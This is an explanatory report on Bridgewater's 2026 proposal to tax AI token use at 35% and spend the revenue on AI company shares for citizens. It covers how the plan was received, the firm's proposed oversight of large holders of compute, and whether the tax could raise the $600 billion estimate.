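# Bridgewater's proposal for an AI token tax to buy the public shares in AI companies

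## Bridgewater, AI tokens and how work is taxed today

In 2026 the American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates proposed a "token tax", a tax on the use of artificial intelligence. The government would use the revenue to buy shares in the leading AI companies and give them to citizens in place of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.

Bridgewater proposed a tax rate of 35% and estimated that the tax would raise up to $600 billion by 2030, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, a trade-press report of 6 October 2026. Parts of the plan are older. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* recounts that Bill Gates raised the idea of a "robot tax" in 2017 and that Senator Bernie Sanders and others later took it up. Bridgewater added the idea of pairing a tax on AI use with a handout of shares.

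### The firm

A hedge fund is a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. Its managers can borrow to make larger bets, and they can bet on prices falling as well as rising. Bridgewater is a "macro" fund, meaning it trades mainly on its view of whole economies (interest rates, inflation, currencies and growth) rather than of single companies. It dates its founding to 1975 and serves large institutional investors, not the general public. It managed $92.1 billion in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater founder Dalio fully exits hedge fund giant*, which called it the largest hedge fund in the world.

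Nir Bar Dea, the chief executive, and Greg Jensen, the managing chief investment officer, do most of the firm's public talking about AI. Bar Dea became co-chief executive in January 2022 and now holds the post alone. Jensen joined in 1996, straight from Dartmouth College, and sits on the board. According to Bridgewater's profile *Greg Jensen*, he runs its Pure Alpha strategy and AIA Labs, an in-house group that uses AI and machine learning to invest. The profile also includes his charitable work on effective altruism (a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time) and on the safe development of AI. Bridgewater therefore builds and uses AI and invests in markets that AI moves, as well as commenting on it.

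On 4 August 2026, Jensen and Bar Dea published "Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime" with their colleagues Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. Bridgewater summarises the paper on its *Research & Insights* page as a call for immediate policy action on AI. The token tax appears to come from this paper.

Many people still associate Bridgewater with its founder, Ray Dalio, who no longer has any part in running it. He stepped down as chief executive in 2017 and handed over control in 2022. In July 2025 he sold his remaining shares and left the board, as Bloomberg Law's *Bridgewater Founder Dalio Sells His Remaining Stake in Firm* (2025) reported. In September 2026 he predicted that AI would bring both enormous gains in productivity and a "devastating" bubble, and said that most people were not benefiting adequately from it, as Pringle reported in *Bulls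 and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (2026). His views overlap with some of Bridgewater's worries, but he speaks only for himself, and the token tax is the current management's proposal.

### Tokens, and how companies sell AI

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, small units that are often only part of a word. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is several. A thousand tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750 words. Software can also split images and sound into tokens.

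The model processes the tokens of a request and then generates its answer one token at a time, with a new round of calculation for each. Engineers call this use of a trained model "inference". More tokens require more calculation, so the number of tokens roughly measures the computing a request uses. Even the Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, which opposes taxes on computing, describes tokens as essential for measuring computing power and "sometimes" for pricing it.

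Only some customers pay by the token, mostly software developers and businesses whose programs send requests straight to an AI company's servers. Suppose the company charges $5 for every million tokens the model reads and $25 for every million it writes. (These prices are invented, but AI companies often do charge more for writing than for reading.) A law firm sends in a 30,000-word contract and asks for a 750-word summary. The contract comes to about 40,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents to read. The summary comes to about 1,000 tokens, which cost 2.5 cents to write, bringing the total to 22.5 cents.

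That bill can grow quickly. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the customer typically pays for those tokens too, at the higher price. If the model in this example wrote 9,000 tokens of reasoning first, the bill would double to 45 cents. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may reread the same contract at every step.

Most individuals never see this kind of charge. They pay a flat monthly subscription or nothing, and the company limits how much they can use. Someone who writes software all day can use far more tokens on a $20 subscription than someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

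AI also reaches people inside other products. A word processor, search engine or customer-service system may use a model in the background. The customer pays one price for the whole product, or nothing if advertising covers the cost. The product's maker may buy tokens from an AI company or run its own model.

Some organisations don't buy AI services. Instead, they download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it on their own machines. They pay for chips, electricity and staff. The model still reads and writes tokens, but nobody sells them, so there is no price per token and no invoice for them.

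### What a tax on tokens would be

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines token taxes as usage-based surcharges on inference that the seller adds at the point of sale. The surcharge can take two forms.

A percentage tax is a share of the price. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a surcharge of, for example, 10% on token charges, with the proceeds reserved for displaced workers. That would add 2.25 cents to the law firm's 22.5-cent job. A unit tax is a fixed sum for each unit sold, like a fuel tax charged per gallon. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on the same job (41,000 tokens, read and written) would be about 2 cents.

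At today's prices in this example, the two taxes are about the same size. If the AI company halved its prices, the 10% tax would fall by half, to a little over 1 cent, while the unit tax would stay at 2 cents and so double as a share of the price. If prices rose, the 10% tax would rise with them and the unit tax would become a smaller share of the price. Bridgewater expressed its rate as a percentage, so the tax's revenue would depend on how much customers spend on AI rather than directly on the number of tokens.

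The tax base is the total amount to which a tax rate applies. For a percentage tax on tokens, the base is all the spending that the law counts as AI use; for a unit tax, it is the number of tokens. Revenue is the rate multiplied by the base, but raising the rate can shrink the base because people may buy less of something that costs more. The base also depends on what the law covers. A tax on only pay-per-token sales would leave out subscriptions, AI inside other products, and every model that an organisation runs for itself.

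### Shares, public funds and basic income

Bridgewater proposes that the government use the revenue to buy equity stakes, meaning part-ownership of companies in the form of shares. Someone with 1% of a company's shares is entitled to 1% of the dividends it pays and usually has 1% of the votes at its meetings. The share price rises and falls with what investors expect the company to earn. A company can grow for years without paying a dividend. Its shareholders then gain only if the share price rises, and they can spend that gain only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

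Share ownership in the United States is very unequal. According to Pringle, who uses Federal Reserve data for the second quarter of 2026, the poorer half of households held $0.37 trillion in company shares and mutual funds, while the richest 0.1% held $16.15 trillion, about 44 times as much.

A government can let its people benefit from shares without giving them any by setting up a public wealth fund (also called a sovereign wealth fund), which holds investments on behalf of a country's or state's people. One such fund, the Brunei Investment Agency, took a stake of nearly 20% in Bridgewater itself in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public wealth fund for AI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year would hand over part of their equity, seven commissioners would oversee the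 fund, and Americans would receive a 5% dividend from it each year. The fund would own the shares, whereas Bridgewater's proposal would pass ownership to citizens.

Under a universal basic income, the government gives everyone regular cash payments rather than shares, whether or not they work and whatever they earn. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, requires a lost job, and a state pension requires a certain age and usually a record of work. The money for a basic income normally comes from taxes, so a legislature sets the amount and can change it, whereas a shareholder's income depends on the company.

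### Taxes on wages and on software

Bridgewater argues that AI-generated work should have no tax advantage over human labour, which is subject to payroll taxes, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026). The argument depends on how the US tax system treats salaries compared with software bills.

The federal government taxes salaries through income tax and payroll tax. Income tax rates rise from 10% on the lowest slice of taxable income to 37% on the highest. Payroll tax funds Social Security (mainly pensions) and part of Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people). The employer and the employee each pay 6.2% of wages for Social Security, up to a yearly ceiling, and 1.45% for Medicare, with no ceiling, so most workers and their employers pay 7.65% each. Weinberg wanted the 10% token surcharge to match what employers pay in payroll taxes.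 It is higher than 7.65%, although employers also pay for unemployment insurance. Most states also tax income.

Companies pay no payroll tax on software. A company that subscribes to an AI service deducts the cost from its revenue when calculating its taxable profit, which the federal government taxes at 21%. It deducts wages in the same way, so the tax on profits does not by itself favour a subscription over an employee. Companies used to have to spread the deduction for a large equipment purchase over several years, but since 2025 the law has again let them deduct the full cost of most machinery, including computer servers, in the first year. Some states charge sales tax on software subscriptions, but the country has no national sales tax.

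The company selling the AI service also pays payroll tax on its own staff and corporate tax on any profit it makes. Money that a firm moves from salaries to AI therefore stays in the tax system as someone else's wages or profit. The effect on public revenue depends on how much of the money becomes profit and how heavily the government taxes that profit.

### Why less income from work means a smaller tax base

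Roughly 85% of US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes on people and their work, according to Kritik Bakis. The figure somewhat overstates how much comes from taxing wages, since people also pay income tax on dividends, interest and gains from selling shares. But wages make up most of the income these taxes cover, and payroll tax applies to almost nothing else.

Income from capital (profits, dividends, interest, rent and rising asset prices) is harder to tax. A company pays tax on its profit and its shareholders pay again on their dividends, so the official rates are not especially low. But much of this income escapes the second tax, because shareholders owe nothing on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell, and pension funds and charities mostly owe nothing even then.

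Consider a hypothetical economy with $100 of income, of which $60 is wages and $40 comes from capital. The government taxes wages at 25% (including 15 points of payroll tax) and capital income at 15%, so it raises $15 from wages and $6 from capital, for a total of $21. If AI takes over some of the work and $10 moves from wages to capital, total income stays the same, but tax revenue falls to $20, with $12.50 from wages and $7.50 from capital.

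The loss is about 5%, which modest growth could offset. Payroll tax revenue falls much more, by a sixth, from $9 to $7.50. At the new split between wages and capital, the whole economy would have to grow by 20% to bring it back to $9. Social Security depends on that revenue, and in this example it would have a shortfall even if the economy were growing well.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work. They conclude that such machines may gradually erode both main bases of modern taxation, labour income and human consumption. They expect this to happen in two stages. First, as human labour becomes less central to the economy, taxes on consumption may become the main source of revenue. Later, once autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves, human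 consumption also becomes too narrow a base. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they write that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour.

That is an extreme case, and milder ones are easier to handle. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for capital. They call the nature, timing and size of the changes highly uncertain. The effect on the budget depends heavily on how these changes combine. If AI raises output and most people keep their jobs at higher pay, the present tax base grows. It shrinks if wages fall outright, and it grows more slowly than the economy if nearly all the new income goes to the owners of capital.

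## What Bridgewater said, and how it was received

Bridgewater published its paper on AI policy on 4 August 2026, but the token tax became news only on 5 October, when the New York Post reported on it. In those two months, Jensen and Bar Dea spoke and wrote mainly about AI accidents, job losses and the small number of companies that control most computing capacity. Their full plan combines the tax and public shares with much closer supervision of those companies. By early December, no lawmaker, federal agency or AI lab (a company that trains the most capable models) appears to have endorsed it.

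### Before the paper

In an earlier assessment of AI's near-term effects on employment, Bridgewater judged that the risk of a sharp rise in job losses from AI "this year remains modest". Few companies had adopted AI deeply enough to replace their own staff. The exceptions were mostly in information, technology and professional services, which employ a small share of all workers. The firm also expected a severe shortage of computing capacity to last "well into next year and beyond", making AI too expensive or too unreliable for many companies to depend on.

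On 27 July 2026, Jensen and the other two co-chief investment officers, Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour, sent clients a memo about government intervention in AI. They wrote that regulation plays a key part in making harmful outcomes less likely, but warned that it could also disrupt the boom in AI investment by lowering returns or making long-term investments more uncertain, according to *桥水联席CIO警告：政府干预或会增加AI投资不确定性* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网).

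Jensen returned to the subject the next day in a quarterly call about AIA Labs, the firm's in-house AI group. Jensen (2026), in *A Critical Time for AI*, argued that more capable models bring greater safety risks, and that these risks are a reason to regulate AI. He also thought that regulation, difficulty getting customers to adopt AI, and competition from cheaper models could slow the AI labs' revenue growth. He expected the labs to run short of capital soon. Slower revenue growth would leave less spending for a token tax to cover, so Jensen's outlook matters for the $600 billion estimate.

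Bridgewater was therefore telling its clients that regulation was necessary and could hurt their AI investments. A week later, it publicly called for more regulation.

### The August paper

Bridgewater summarises the paper in one sentence, saying that governments must act immediately to reduce the risks of "widespread societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents", because otherwise AI will not reach its full potential. Jensen, Bar Dea and their two co-authors thus present regulation as a condition for the benefits of AI. Bridgewater does not mention a tax or shares in this summary.

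The evidence linking this paper to the token tax is circumstantial but strong. Hedgeweek attributed the tax to "a recent paper" by Jensen, Bar Dea and other senior executives, without giving its title or date. The August paper has the right authors and makes the same call for immediate policy action that HedgeCo.Net attributed to the recent paper. Bridgewater lists no other paper by the two men between August and late October, only essays, talks and interviews. Two months is a long time for financial news to keep calling a paper "recent", but Bridgewater's website has a second entry under the same title, dated 9 September, so the firm may have reissued it.

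Two trade publications, Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net, reported the 35% tax rate and the $600 billion estimate, but both took them from one New York Post article. There is little reason to doubt the numbers, since a firm of Bridgewater's size could easily have asked for a correction if it had been misquoted. Neither trade publication explained how Bridgewater had calculated the $600 billion, which spending the tax would cover, or whether the total was for one year or several.

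### Essays and interviews, August to October

Jensen and Bar Dea made their argument to general readers on 14 August, in a guest essay for The New York Times. According to Bridgewater's summary, they wrote that choices made now would determine whether people share broadly in AI's benefits. Of the firm's short descriptions of its public statements, this one comes closest to the idea of giving citizens shares. On 27 August the two men discussed AI policy with their colleague Jim Haskel, covering the regulation of AI development, the risk of a major safety incident, and ways to prepare for job losses.

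Jensen was much blunter in a podcast on 11 September. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid-19 spread around the world. He said history suggested that nobody would act until AI started killing people, which he was sure would happen. He thought it far better to start dealing with the problem before then, according to 东方财富网's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026), another Eastmoney report.

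That warning made headlines more than three weeks before the tax proposal did. McIntyre (2026), in *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*, described it as a warning about human survival and called Jensen's reasoning "hard to dismiss".

In an interview with the technology publication The Information on 17 September, Jensen said governments should regulate the largest owners of computing capacity the way they regulate the most important banks. He also described an AI investor that AIA Labs was building, with people in charge of controlling its risks.

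The New York Post's article of 5 October added the token tax and reported that Bridgewater had discussed its ideas informally in Washington with policymakers from both parties. HedgeCo.Net called this a move from research to "actively lobbying", which may overstate what happened. US law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if they are paid to contact officials repeatedly and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client or employer on lobbying. An investment manager who gives a few briefings could fall well short of that. Neither HedgeCo.Net nor Hedgeweek named any of the policymakers or described their reactions.

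Bridgewater did not follow the Post's article with a public campaign for the tax. In a talk on 14 October, Jensen argued that AI and "modern mercantilism" reinforce each other, concentrating power and provoking a backlash, according to Bridgewater's web page *Artificial Intelligence*. (Mercantilism is the use of trade and industrial policy to increase a country's wealth and power relative to others.) On 26 October, Jensen and Bar Dea published a guest essay in The Economist in which they answered people who doubt that AI needs new rules and set out principles for regulating it well. A token tax does not appear in Bridgewater's descriptions of the talk, the essay, or the August and September statements. Although the tax made the plan distinctive, the firm's public argument gave more space to safety and the concentration of computing power.

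### What the money would pay for

Jensen would rather give citizens shares than pay them cash, partly because politicians would have less control over when and how people benefit. But Hedgeweek reported that the revenue could also go toward cutting taxes on workers and supporting people who lose their jobs to automation.

Buying shares, cutting payroll taxes and helping displaced workers would all draw on the same token tax revenue. US payroll taxes raised about $1.7 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. Even if the token tax raised $600 billion in a single year, spending all of it on payroll tax cuts would replace only about a third of payroll tax revenue and leave nothing for shares or displaced workers. If the government split the $600 billion equally among the three, it could cut payroll taxes by about 12%.

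The choice also determines who benefits and when. A payroll tax cut helps people who have jobs, starting with their next pay cheque, while support for displaced workers helps those who have lost theirs. Shares could reach every citizen, but they may pay little for years. Bridgewater's argument that AI should have no tax advantage over human labour fits the payroll tax cut best, because workers would become cheaper to employ as the token tax made AI more expensive. Spending the revenue on shares would not lower the cost of employing workers. Neither trade publication reported how Bridgewater would divide the money.

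### Oversight of the largest owners of compute

The rest of the plan concerns power and safety. Jensen suggested extra scrutiny for any company that controls more than about 5% of US or global compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. He expects a small number of companies to control a substantial share of the world's compute within a few years, which he thinks would give them too much economic and strategic power.

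He took the idea from banking. Regulators treat a bank as systemically important if its failure could damage the whole financial system. Such a bank must keep more of its own money to absorb losses, pass regular tests of how it would cope in a crisis, and plan for its own orderly failure. Governments tightened these rules after the 2008 financial crisis forced them to rescue banks that were too big to let fail.

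Only a few companies would exceed the 5% threshold, which applies to a company's share of either US or world compute. At most 19 companies could each hold more than 5% of either total, and there would be far fewer with the concentration that Jensen expects. A company with 8% of US compute and 4% of the world's would qualify. So would a Chinese company with 6% of the world's compute and none in the United States, though American regulators would have little power over it.

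The threshold could also cover companies that don't train leading models. Many AI labs rent computing capacity from cloud companies, which own the data centres. 杨, in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, a Chinese account of the interview with The Information, pointed out that Jensen's idea would extend regulation from model developers to companies that hold large amounts of compute. A law would have to specify whether "control" means owning the chips or using them. Otherwise a lab could stay below 5% by renting, and a cloud company could argue that its customers control the machines.

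According to the same account, Jensen went further. He said regulators could consider capping how much compute any one company may hold, and compared this to position limits. Some financial markets use these to restrict how large a bet a single trader can hold, partly to stop anyone from cornering the market. A cap is a much stronger measure than extra supervision because it stops a company from adding compute once it reaches the limit. Jensen also wanted regulatory standards for every AI model that enters the US market. These would cover foreign models and small developers far below the 5% line.

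The comparison with banks is more useful for deciding which companies to supervise than for deciding what the supervisors should do. A bank's capital absorbs losses when loans go bad, but there is no obvious equivalent for a company whose model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. Testing models before release is more like the tests that banks undergo, but regulators would need to know which dangers to test for.

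Bridgewater's proposal for interviews addresses part of that problem. Hedgeweek reported that government officials would regularly question AI lab employees about the risks of emerging models and what the labs were doing about them. Employees often know about a model's dangerous behaviour months before the public does. With regular interviews, they would not have to decide whether to become whistleblowers, because officials would come to them. How well this worked would depend on details the trade press did not report, such as whether employees could speak without their managers present and whether the law would protect them from retaliation.

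Congress could adopt either the oversight or the tax alone, but adopting both would create a tension. If citizens owned shares in the leading AI companies, a strict cap on compute could reduce their value, and millions of voters would have a financial reason to oppose it. Shareholders would benefit from the fastest possible growth, at least in the short run, while Jensen's warnings about accidents are an argument for more caution.

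### Bridgewater's interests

Bridgewater has acknowledged that the taxes and regulations it recommends would apply to itself, according to HedgeCo.Net. The tax could apply to a fund that the firm launched in 2024, which makes its decisions mainly by machine learning and had almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, as Fortune (2024) reported. The fund relies on technology that Bridgewater had spent over a decade developing, so how much tax the firm would pay depends partly on whether the law covers models that a company runs for itself. The 5% threshold would not burden Bridgewater, since no hedge fund owns close to that share of US compute.

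The tax would also be small next to the money the firm manages. If Bridgewater spent $20 million a year on AI models (an invented figure), a 35% tax would add $7 million to the bill, assuming sellers left their prices unchanged. A gain of 0.01% on the $92.1 billion it managed in 2025 would be worth $9.2 million, though most of that would belong to clients. Bridgewater's willingness to pay the tax is therefore weak evidence that it has no financial interest in the plan.

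Observers quoted by the Post said Bridgewater's AI investments could benefit if AI were adopted more smoothly and with less opposition. If public anger led to a ban on new data centres, for example, AI companies might lose far more than they would under a predictable tax. Government purchases could also raise the price of AI shares, which would benefit existing shareholders. Jensen himself was an early investor in OpenAI, according to 东方财富网.

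But the plan could also cost Bridgewater money. A 35% tax would reduce AI companies' sales, their profits or both, and a cap on compute would limit their growth. The July memo shows that the firm's leaders knew regulation could lower returns. A macro fund can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones, so whether Bridgewater gained or lost would depend on what it held when the policy took effect. An outsider cannot tell that from the proposal alone. Bridgewater's conflict of interest is a reason to check its estimates carefully, but it does not show that the policy is bad or that the firm is insincere.

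### Criticisms

According to HedgeCo.Net, critics questioned whether the government could practically measure AI use in order to tax it, and whether buying AI shares with public money would amount to further support for the industry.

The first objection is weaker against a percentage tax than it may seem, because a company that already bills customers for AI can add 35% to the bill without counting tokens. The tax would be harder to apply to AI use that has no separate bill. The second objection concerns the other half of the plan and would apply even if the tax were easy to collect.

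HedgeCo.Net reported no reply from Bridgewater to either point. The Economist essay came out three weeks after the Post's article, but Bridgewater described it as a response to different critics, those who doubt that AI needs new rules at all. The essay's arguments do not show that the token tax is workable.

Other critics had rejected taxes on AI before Bridgewater published its paper. In July, Michel (2026) argued in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that taxing machines to help workers "gets the economics backward" and would harm the people it was meant to help. The article appeared in the Washington Post and on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The objection applies to any tax on AI use, no matter how the government spends the money.

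### The plan's political standing in early December 2026

Michel wrote because taxing AI had become a popular idea in both parties. President Donald Trump wanted AI companies to give "something back to the public", and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was open to taxing them. Trump had also spoken warmly of public ownership, telling reporters on 5 June that the public could become partners in the AI revolution and that "it would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

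Members of Congress have made proposals similar to both halves of Bridgewater's plan. Bernie Sanders proposed his public fund of AI shares in June, two months before Bridgewater's paper. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, then introduced a bill to tax tokens. The money would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 1 September 2026). Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a large group of left-wing Democrats. Bill Gates also supports taxing tokens. Even so, The New York Times called the question of how best to tax AI "somewhat obscure" in an interview with Casar, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*.

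The proposals from Sanders and Casar show that each idea has some support on its own. Nothing public suggests that either man took his proposal from Bridgewater, and neither combines the two ideas as the firm does. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would collect a token tax, did not say whether they supported such taxes, Osmonbekov reported.

The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and investors immediately worried that the result would slow data centre construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The victory gives sponsors of AI taxes more influence in the Congress that meets in January 2027. But unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so Casar would have to reintroduce the token tax. The AI measure he called a priority for the new Congress was a ban on AI systems that build better AI, according to Reason's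 *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

Some campaigners would rather tax the owners of AI companies than the use of AI. On 19 November, Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) reported on calls to tax the extreme wealth created by AI companies' stock-market listings. One campaigner warned that the industry would now have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable". Such a tax would fall on founders and early investors, whereas a token tax could fall partly on ordinary customers. Progressive Democrats who want to tax AI therefore have at least one popular alternative to Bridgewater's token tax.

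Any new tax would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. On the day of the campaigners' warning, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). That position conflicts most directly with Bridgewater's proposals for bank-style supervision, limits on compute and standards for models, so he is most likely to block these rules, which Jensen and Bar Dea have spent most of their time defending. It does not clearly rule out a tax, and his remarks in June suggest that he might accept some form of public shareholding, the part of the plan closest to what he has said he wants.

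## Could the tax raise $600 billion by 2030?

It could, if Bridgewater means the total over several years. AI spending would have to grow by between 15% and 70% a year, depending on how much of today's spending the tax covers. Raising $600 billion in 2030 alone would take much faster growth. Either way, the government would probably gain a good deal less than $600 billion, because customers would buy less AI and other taxes would bring in less.

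### Two readings of the estimate

The 35% tax could generate "as much as" $600 billion "by 2030", in Hedgeweek's wording. That could mean $600 billion a year by the time 2030 arrives, or $600 billion in total from the start of the tax to the end of 2030. Bridgewater's public summary of the August paper does not settle the question or give any assumptions, but the rate and the total are enough to work out the tax base that the estimate implies:

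$600 billion ÷ 0.35 ≈ $1.71 trillion

On the first reading, customers would spend $1.71 trillion on AI in 2030. That is more than 5% of US GDP in 2025 and about one-seventh of the wages US employers paid in 2024. On the second reading, customers would spend the $1.71 trillion over several years. If the tax began in January 2027, spending would average about $430 billion a year and the tax would raise about $150 billion of that annually.

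The wording slightly favours the running total, since people who mean a yearly sum usually write "a year", but a reporter could easily have dropped those words. "As much as" suggests that $600 billion is the top of a range.

### What customers spend on AI now

OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). News outlets had widely reported $70 billion in September, but that figure counted sales through partners in full, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

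That accounting difference matters for a tax because adding up companies' revenue can count the same money twice. In an invented example, a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI lab's model, and the cloud company passes $20 of it to the lab. The lab can report $20 in revenue, or report $100 and treat the other $80 as a cost. The cloud company may also report the $100 as sales. The two companies' revenue then adds up to $120 or $200, although the customer paid only $100.

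Two other overlaps can inflate the total. Cloud companies may count the rent they receive from AI labs as AI revenue, even though the labs pay it out of their own sales or their investors' money. Software companies buy tokens from a lab and resell them inside their own products. An estimate of the tax base should include only what the final customer pays. For OpenAI, $70 billion is therefore a better starting point than $50 billion, as long as nobody adds the partners' sales to it.

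Anthropic, which also counts partner sales in full, announced in April 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Even without any growth since then, the two labs' customers were paying about $100 billion a year. Google, Microsoft, Meta and many smaller companies also sell AI, often inside other products, which makes their AI revenue hard to separate. A range of $100 billion to $300 billion for 2026 is a rough guess, but wide enough to test Bridgewater's number.

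The tax base could vary widely within that range, or fall outside it, depending on how the law defines the tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on AI revenue, tokens and cloud computing as separate options. A cloud computing tax could cover servers rented for non-AI uses, and including them would make $1.71 trillion much easier to reach. A narrow token tax could miss sales to customers abroad and free services funded by advertising.

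### How fast spending would have to grow

The table shows the steady yearly growth in taxable spending that would raise $600 billion under each reading, assuming for now that customers do not react to the tax.

| Taxable AI spending in 2026 | Growth per year to raise $600 billion in 2030 alone | Growth per year to raise $600 billion over 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 103% | 68% |
| $200 billion | 71% | 33% |
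| $300 billion | 55% | 15% |

The first column counts only spending that the tax would cover. If customers spend $200 billion but half of that comes from people outside the United States who owe no tax, the $100 billion row applies. Starting later makes the running total harder to reach. If Congress passed the tax in 2027, it might not take effect until 2028, and the growth rate needed in the middle row would then rise from 33% to about 40%.

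AI companies have recently grown much faster than any rate in the table. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). But Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, and OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing".

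A bigger obstacle is that fast growth gets harder as sales get larger. A company with $3 billion in sales can triple them by finding $6 billion of new business, but on the path in the top row, customers would have to add about $870 billion of AI spending in 2030 alone, more than eight times what they spent in 2026. In July, Jensen himself warned of slow adoption and competition from cheaper models, and both are reasons to doubt that growth would stay so fast for four years. The running total depends much less on such fast growth, because moderate growth from a base of $200 billion or $300 billion would be enough.

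### Forecasts and investment plans

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company expected its annualized revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If that meant $300 billion, the rest of the industry would have to sell nearly five times as much as OpenAI to reach the $1.71 trillion. Altman's forecast may also have been optimistic, because OpenAI needed to raise money.

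The consulting firm Bain & Company estimated in its 2025 *Technology Report* that the AI industry would need $2 trillion a year in revenue worldwide to pay for the computing capacity required by 2030, and that it would probably fall $800 billion short. Even if the US government could tax all of the remaining $1.2 trillion, which it could not, a 35% tax would raise $420 billion. These figures are only a rough check, because Bain estimated what companies would need to earn rather than what customers would choose to spend.

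In *How We're Processing AI's More Dangerous Phase*, Jensen expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. If they kept investing $650 billion a year, they would eventually have to earn at least that much each year to recover their investment, plus enough to pay for electricity and staff. Some of the investment supports older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so AI customers would not have to cover the full amount.

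On the table's paths to a running total of $600 billion, customers would spend between about $520 billion and $790 billion on AI in 2030. That is close to what the four companies would need for today's investments to pay for themselves, if most of that investment was for AI. The tax would therefore raise roughly $600 billion in total by 2030 if the investments break even. For it to raise $600 billion in 2030 alone, customers would have to spend more than two and a half times the four companies' 2026 investment.

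Some observers doubt that the investments will pay off at all. In *The Cost of Abundance*, Hunchfox (2026) forecast about $3.8 trillion of AI capital spending between 2023 and 2030 and expected that investment to exceed the revenue it produces. Hunchfox is a pseudonymous newsletter writer, so the forecast carries less weight than one from an established institution. But it helps show how demanding the single-year reading is. If customers' spending rose steadily to $1.71 trillion in 2030, it would total between $3.2 trillion and $4 trillion over 2027–2030, about as much as Hunchfox expected companies to invest over eight years.

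### If customers buy less

The arithmetic so far has left out how buyers would react to the tax. Economists measure the strength of that reaction with elasticity, the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a 1% price rise reduces purchases by about 2%.

Suppose that sellers add the whole 35% to their prices. (They might absorb part of it instead, which would change who bears the tax.) If *e* is the elasticity, and stays the same at every price, customers buy 1.35<sup>−*e*</sup> times as much as before. The sellers' revenue before tax shrinks in the same proportion, and so does the government's:

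Revenue = $600 billion × 1.35<sup>−*e*</sup>

| Elasticity | Fall in AI use | Revenue if $600 billion is for 2030 alone | Average yearly revenue if $600 billion is for 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | $516 billion | $129 billion |
| 1 | 26% | $444 billion | $111 billion |
| 2 | 45% | $329 billion | $82 billion |

In the middle row, a company has $1 million a year to spend on AI and keeps to that budget after the tax arrives. It then pays about $741,000 to AI sellers and $259,000 to the government. A forecaster who applied the 35% tax rate to the original $1 million would have expected $350,000 in tax revenue.

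In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and colleagues (2025) estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1, using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between many companies' models. That elasticity would put the single-year revenue at slightly less than $444 billion.

Their estimate may not carry over to a national tax. Developers who use a marketplace can switch models easily, whereas people who pay a flat $20 a month may not cancel when the price goes to $27. A tax would also raise the price of competing models, leaving customers fewer cheap alternatives. Both points suggest that customers would react less than the study found. Over several years, however, customers can redesign their software to use fewer tokens or move to models they run themselves, so the long-run elasticity could be higher.

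Bridgewater's $600 billion estimate may already allow for sales lost to the tax. If so, the firm must have started from a larger sales forecast. With an elasticity of 1, a 35% tax would raise $600 billion in 2030 only if customers would have spent about $2.3 trillion that year without it.

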